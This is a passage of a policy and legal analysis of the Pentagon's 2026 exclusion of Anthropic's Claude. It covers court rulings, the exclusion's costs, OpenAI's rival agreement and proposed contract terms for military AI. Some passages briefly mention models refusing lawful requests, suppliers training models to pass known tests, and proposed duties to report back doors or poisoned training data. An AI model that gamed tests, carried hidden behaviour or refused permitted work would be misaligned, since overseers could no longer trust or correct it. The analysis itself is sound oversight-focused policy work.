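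Government lawyers argued that the errors under section 3252 had made no difference, writing that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action". Judge Lin answered that Hegseth might still have changed his mind with better information, and that Congress might have reacted differently to a proper explanation. Another problem with the government's argument is that it makes an official's failure to listen easier to excuse the more firmly he has made up his mind.

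The June refusal does not prove that earlier notice would have been useless, because by then the Department had more to lose by admitting a mistake than it had at the start. Hegseth had told the public in February, "This decision is final," and the Department had cancelled contracts and spent three months removing Anthropic's product. Still, the refusal is some evidence that earlier notice would not have helped, since the Department had Anthropic's explanation of how Claude works by then and kept the exclusion anyway.

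#### The Hesai decision

On 18 August 2026, five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic, the D.C. Circuit decided a similar dispute in favour of a supplier. The Department had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for some government contracts. The court held that, unless there was a particular need for urgency, the Department had to notify the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing before the listing became final. The court also declined to treat the error as harmless, saying it "cannot presume" that an earlier chance to respond would have had no effect.

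Judge Lin relied on Hesai nine days later, both on the right to a hearing and on harmless error. On 19 August, the day after Hesai was decided, Anthropic had sent the D.C. Circuit panel a letter about a new decision, almost certainly that one.

The two D.C. Circuit rulings do not directly contradict each other, because Congress wrote an urgency exception into section 4713 and the panel considered Anthropic's later opportunity to object adequate. But if a court cannot presume that a Chinese company's objections would have been useless, it should hesitate to presume the same of an American company whose objections would have corrected the first claim in the Department's risk assessment. This tension is the best procedural reason for the full court to reconsider the case.

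The remedies also differed. In Hesai the court found only procedural errors, so it sent the case back to the Department and left the listing in place. Judge Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation because she had also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She refused to suspend her injunction for seven days at the government's request, noting that the government had complied with her March order for five months without identifying any harm.

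### The April order

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case, so the exclusion stayed in force. The judges did not rule on whether the exclusion was lawful, but they called Anthropic's challenges "substantial" and told both sides to explain how far the company could affect its models before and after delivery.

The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost sales from the government even if it won. But they considered the harm mainly financial. They found no sign that the company had stopped speaking out, and they noted that the publicity may have helped it, because Amodei had told staff that Claude's app was second in the App Store. They weighed this harm against the burden of making the military "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor" during a war.

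That burden was smaller than the order suggests. Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March had left the Department free to stop using Claude by ordinary means, and a stay of the section 4713 exclusion could have done the same. The stay would mainly have affected contractors, because the Department would have had to give instructions contract by contract. The judges had better reason to think that even a stay of this kind would involve a court in the military's choice of technology at a bad moment.

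The refusal left the exclusion in force until the court ruled on it. By then the exclusion had lasted 206 days, longer than the 180 days the Department had allowed for removing Claude. The switch to other models was nearly complete, so a victory for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent it.

### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

Anthropic's executives said that more than 100 enterprise customers were worried, and they forecast losses of 50 to 100 percent of defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in total revenue for 2026. The executives had good reason to stress these figures, although Judge Lin noted that the government had not rebutted them.

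The first figure is a count of worried enquiries, not cancelled contracts. The forecast assumed that all the measures would remain in force, including the order that contractors end all business with Anthropic, so it cannot be used to estimate what the narrower section 4713 exclusion has cost. The Department's own agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so other customers would have had to account for nearly all of a loss of several billion. Amodei said on 5 March that the formal designation did not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and the D.C. Circuit quoted that statement when it refused the stay.

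Government lawyers pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Judge Lin gave these reports little weight because her injunction had already blocked the measures she was reviewing. But the injunction never covered the section 4713 exclusion, so the company was growing while that exclusion was in force. This growth suggests that exclusion from the Department's work did not cripple Anthropic, and that the threat to its other business came mostly from the February orders. The reports do not show how much faster the company might have grown without the exclusion.

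The Department also did little to limit the confusion. When Michael announced in September that the designation still stood, he added that it applied "for the Defense Industrial Base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The remaining exclusion covers only contractors' work for the Department, but a customer who read just those words could easily have thought it covered everything contractors do.

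The section 4713 exclusion has no fixed end date. The statute requires the head of an agency to review such determinations every year, so Hegseth must complete the first review by March 2027.

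## Writing contracts that protect both buyer and supplier

The Department could have addressed most of its worries about Claude by negotiating terms for how Anthropic delivers, changes and withdraws the model. The two sides would not have had to agree about surveillance or autonomous weapons first, because such terms mostly protect uses that both accept. However, each term has drawbacks and can fail.

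### Keeping the model predictable

A fixed-version term bars the supplier from replacing a model that the buyer has accepted. It addresses Michael's fear that Claude might change during an operation. Claude Gov's weights already stay the same after delivery, but the term would legally require this. The buyer can check with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters a single weight. A matching hash shows that the model in use is the one the buyer tested, but not that the tested model was harmless. Under this term, the buyer has to work with an ageing model and the supplier has to support old versions. A term that covers only the weights is not enough, because an operator can also change a model's behaviour by rewriting the instructions or filters around it.

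To address undisclosed guardrails, a notice term might require the supplier to describe each new version 60 days ahead and list any task it has newly trained the model to decline. That would delay improvements and might expose trade secrets. The supplier also can't disclose side effects it doesn't know about, and a dishonest supplier would leave things out, although that would breach the contract. Faults need faster notice than planned changes. In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would require AI contractors to report stolen weights or poisoned training data within 72 hours. They would have seven days to report a back door or dangerous behaviour they had not previously disclosed.

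The Department already tests new versions of Claude Gov. A contract can add a pass mark and a consequence for failing. For example, the model might have to complete at least 999 of every 1,000 lawful requests in an agreed test, and the buyer could keep the old version and pay nothing for the new one until it passes. This protects the buyer from unexpected refusals, whatever their cause. Good tests take staff time and sometimes classified data, and testers have to keep writing new ones because a supplier that knows the questions can train the model to pass them. Even good tests can miss rare or hidden behaviour. The buyer also loses this protection if commanders waive the tests to get a newer model.

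Barring the supplier from remote access addresses the buyer's fear that the supplier could shut the system down, and has been government policy since June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Without remote access, the supplier cannot fix faults quickly or see whether the buyer respects its limits, though reviews by an auditor with a security clearance could restore some of that oversight. The bar fails if it binds only the developer, since a cloud provider may still be able to cut the service.

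### Defining a forbidden use

Suppose a contract contains this clause:

> The Department shall not use the model for lethal autonomous warfare.

Hundreds of drones then attack a base at night, as in the scenario Michael put to Anthropic, and the commander wants the model to aim a laser at them. During the attack, the Department and the supplier argue over what "lethal" and "autonomous" mean. The Department argues that destroying a drone kills nobody. The supplier replies that the model is choosing targets by itself and that some of the approaching aircraft may have crews.

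A more precise clause could borrow from Gillibrand's bill. She defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". She also makes an exception for supervised systems that defend bases, and vehicles or ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. Adapted for a contract, that might become:

> The Department shall not use the model to select and attack a target unless an operator has chosen that target or a specific group of targets. As an exception, the model may select and attack incoming missiles, drones and crewed or uncrewed aircraft to defend an occupied base, ship or vehicle. A commander must set the area and period in advance, and a trained operator must be on duty and able to stop the attack.

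The commander now knows that the base may use the laser if a trained operator is awake, and the Department knows in advance that it has to keep one on duty.

The precise clause would produce narrower disputes. The supplier might say that nobody could really have stopped a laser that was hitting several drones a second. The two sides might disagree about whether "every truck on this road" is a specific group, or whether an operator who accepts a suggestion after a two-second glance has chosen the target. But they could argue these points afterwards using the system's records, if the contract requires the Department to keep them.

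Precise clauses are harder to negotiate. Both sides can sign the vague clause while meaning different things by it, but before signing the precise one they have to agree about crewed aircraft, and they may not be able to. A precise clause also becomes outdated quickly as weapons change, so it needs a review date.

#### Exceptions in an emergency

No list of exceptions can cover every case, so the contract also needs a procedure for the ones it misses. According to Michael, the Department would have had to call Anthropic and wait for permission. A better term would name a contact on each side who is available at any hour, give the supplier perhaps two hours to answer, and treat silence as consent. In an emergency, the commander could act first and report the use within three days.

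This term removes the danger of a missile arriving while an officer is on the phone, but the supplier can no longer prevent the first emergency use. The term fails if officials call ordinary missions emergencies, or if the supplier's contact lacks the clearance to hear the facts. Abuse would be harder if the contract limited how often the Department could use the emergency route and required a joint review afterward.

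### Disputes and departures

The government's standard contract for commercial products requires the supplier to keep working while the parties resolve a dispute. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was for a prototype, so it needed its own term requiring this. Such a term would have obliged the company to carry out the gradual withdrawal that Amodei later offered.

A duty of continued service requires the supplier to keep working even if it believes the customer is breaking the contract. Limiting the duty to undisputed uses would help, but the contract would still have to settle whether a disputed use continues until a court rules. Letting it continue would favor the Department over the supplier, and stopping it would do the reverse. As a compromise, the emergency procedure could apply, so that the use stops unless a commander certifies an urgent need. The duty does not guarantee service if the supplier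 goes bankrupt or the cloud provider has made no similar promise.

A contract can make the buyer less dependent on one supplier by requiring that supplier to help with a switch to another. The help has to last as long as the switch takes, which was about seven months for Claude. It could include handing over the Department's data, instructions and test results in a form that other companies can use. The buyer also has to pay to keep a second model ready. This requirement fails if staff have built their work around how one model behaves, or if no rival performs well enough.

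Congress encouraged this kind of planning in the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. It told the intelligence agencies to write model contract terms that reduce dependence on a supplier's proprietary information. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* pointed out that agencies do not have to use these terms, but argued that stronger data rights would make it easier to leave a supplier that performs badly.

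### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's order against Anthropic, and published the main clauses the next day. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's limits. But the contract allows the Department to use the model "for all lawful purposes", and its clauses prohibit less than OpenAI's list does.

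The weapons clause bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it sets no limit where the Department's policy lets a weapon act alone.

The surveillance clause is stronger. On 2 March OpenAI and the Department added wording that rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Some officials think the government can legally buy such data without a warrant. The Department seems to have accepted a supplier's limit on something the law may allow, on the same day Michael wrote his memo about Anthropic. Government lawyers could still read the clause narrowly, because it covers only deliberate surveillance and begins with "Consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI also said that the Department's intelligence agencies, such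 as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its services.

| | Anthropic's terms before the break | OpenAI's published agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control |
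| Other decisions | No similar limit among the two in dispute | No high-stakes decisions that existing rules reserve for a human |
| Where the model runs | On government-approved systems that Anthropic does not control | Only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI runs |
| Supplier's control after delivery | Cannot see prompts or change the running model | Can run and update filters; its own cleared staff take part |

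By its own account, OpenAI has more technical control than Anthropic had. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the filters and other software that check how people use the model). If the Department mainly feared that a supplier could interfere with a working system, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Claude Gov did.

The Department can answer that it knew about these safeguards when it signed and that OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes. But the published clauses don't settle what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. The president's June memorandum makes that gap more serious, because OpenAI's filters are clearly consistent with it only if the Department's approval of the contract also covers every later update.

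#### How well OpenAI's safeguards work

OpenAI says its model cannot power fully autonomous weapons because it runs only in the cloud, and such weapons need a model on the device itself. That argument is persuasive for a drone whose radio link an enemy can jam, but less so for a launcher on a base with a reliable connection. Filters can't completely prevent the model's use in autonomous weapons either, because a request to rank approaching vehicles by threat looks the same whether an analyst reads the answer or a weapon acts on it.

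In his leaked memorandum, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater." That criticism is fair for filters that cannot detect how an answer is used, but it understates the value of the cloud-only rule, which keeps copies of the model off weapons. Before the memorandum leaked, OpenAI had published a response to an earlier Anthropic post, arguing that its red lines were easier to enforce than Anthropic's because other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies. That is largely right about Claude Gov, where the usage policy was only a contractual limit.

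OpenAI's claim that later changes in the law would not loosen the contract's limits is harder to accept. OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". But the published text cites a dated weapons rule only once, in a sentence about testing that refers to the January 2023 version of the Department's directive on autonomous weapons. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. In June, President Trump ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days. If the human control sentence refers to whatever policy is in force at the time, the Department can loosen OpenAI's limit by rewriting its own rules.

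OpenAI says it can terminate the contract if the Department breaks it. That right protects the supplier, but a military buyer would want a long notice period.

Michigan Public reported in February that Google and xAI had also accepted lawful use without further limits. OpenAI said it had asked the Department to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, and told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic.

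### Standard licences and the rules of 2026

Federal law has favoured commercial products since 1994. Agencies normally buy them on commercial terms and add only clauses that the law requires or that match ordinary business practice. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four trade associations filed to support Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, explains this. The Department's preference for a software seller's public licence follows the same principle and also leaves the buyer free to refuse.

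The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called "all lawful use" "highly unusual language" for a contract. In 2026 officials tried to make it standard. Hegseth's January order covered the Department's AI contracts, and in March the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft clause for its own AI contracts, which other agencies can use. According to Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* (2026), the draft would have required contractors to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful government purpose.

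After industry objected, GSA dropped that licence. Its June draft would let the government use a model only for the purposes and work defined in each contract, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The contractor would not have to hand over model weights or trade secrets. GSA set an August deadline for comments.

The president's June memorandum comes closest to a general rule against restrictions, although it does not contain the phrase "all lawful uses". He ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The order extends to subcontracts, and agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026),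 interpreted the order as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

The memorandum's wording also supports a narrower reading. It targets a company's "capability" to prevent use, and a written ban gives Anthropic no means of stopping a model that runs on the Department's computers. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, made a related distinction in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. He argued that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may do, which he wants Congress to determine.

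#### What Congress has proposed

The fiscal 2026 defence act gives suppliers a little protection. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), Congress specified that one section gives intelligence officials no authority to make a vendor alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". That limit does not give suppliers a right to refuse military uses.

The bills for fiscal 2027 could make some suppliers' limits unnecessary by putting limits into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would require commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force and would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also forbid using AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears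 Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The House committee's version left more to the Department.

The full House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still used the committee's text for the Senate side of its comparison.

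Both bills could also affect licences. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found that each would make "government purpose rights" the default, which generally let the government use, copy and modify material for its own purposes and share it with its contractors. The sponsors were mainly concerned with repairing equipment. If the rule also covered a model's weights, it might override a usage restriction, but it is not clear that it would. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), written on behalf of the businesses that would lose from the change, objected that contractors would need "clear and convincing evidence" to keep tighter control.

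Other proposals deal with procedure. Representative George Whitesides offered an amendment in the House Armed Services Committee (2026) that would give American suppliers with security clearances notice and a chance to respond when the Department acts on a supply chain risk. The amendment would probably have covered Anthropic. In October, a bipartisan group of senators proposed new reporting duties and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

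As described, none of these proposals would require every supplier to accept all lawful uses or would protect a supplier that refuses. The strongest demand for "any lawful use" is still Hegseth's January order, which he or a successor can withdraw without congressional approval.

#### The European approach

The European Union's 2009 directive on defence procurement lets a government reject a company for a contract if it finds that the company lacks the reliability needed to exclude risks to national security. The government may rely on secret evidence. It does not have to call the company an adversary, and in that respect the test is closer to section 4713 than to section 3252.

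The directive also lets buyers deal with their dependence on a supplier in the contract. They can ask bidders to promise extra supplies in a crisis, to give notice of changes in their supply chain, and to hand over drawings and licences if they can no longer provide spare parts. The same promises would suit an AI model, although the drafters had conventional equipment in mind.

### Predicted effects on other contractors

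The four trade associations, including CCIA, expect the exclusion to hurt companies well beyond Anthropic. They have an interest in the outcome because their members sell technology to the government. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote their brief.

Their most concrete complaint is that contractors cannot simply uninstall Claude. Programmers have used it to write code at every level of the contractors' products, and a company often can't tell which lines came from Claude. TechNet and the other associations argued that under the purchasing regulations, the section 4713 exclusion covers anything a contractor uses to perform an affected contract. On that reading, the exclusion would cover a programmer's ordinary Claude subscription whenever the programmer used it for the Department's work.

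The chief information officer's memorandum gave contractors 180 days to confirm compliance, but the associations said contracting officers were demanding action within days or weeks. Exemptions were available only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". Some members expected to need at least six months to replace Claude, and many had found no adequate substitute for some tasks. These claims are plausible and fit the Department's own slow removal of the model, but the associations named no companies and gave no total cost.

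CCIA's prediction about the D.C. Circuit ruling is more speculative. CCIA warns that section 4713 has become a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement" and that the uncertainty may deter technology companies from defence work. But so far Anthropic's main rivals have accepted the Department's terms. Because the Department is a valuable customer, companies that dislike its conditions may accept them anyway.

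Prime contractors have a more immediate reason to change their behaviour. A company that builds a product around one model now risks having to rebuild it if the Department falls out with the developer. It may therefore choose a model whose maker sets no limits, even if another works better. It could also design its products to run on more than one model, which would cost more at the start but protect it if a supplier left for any reason.
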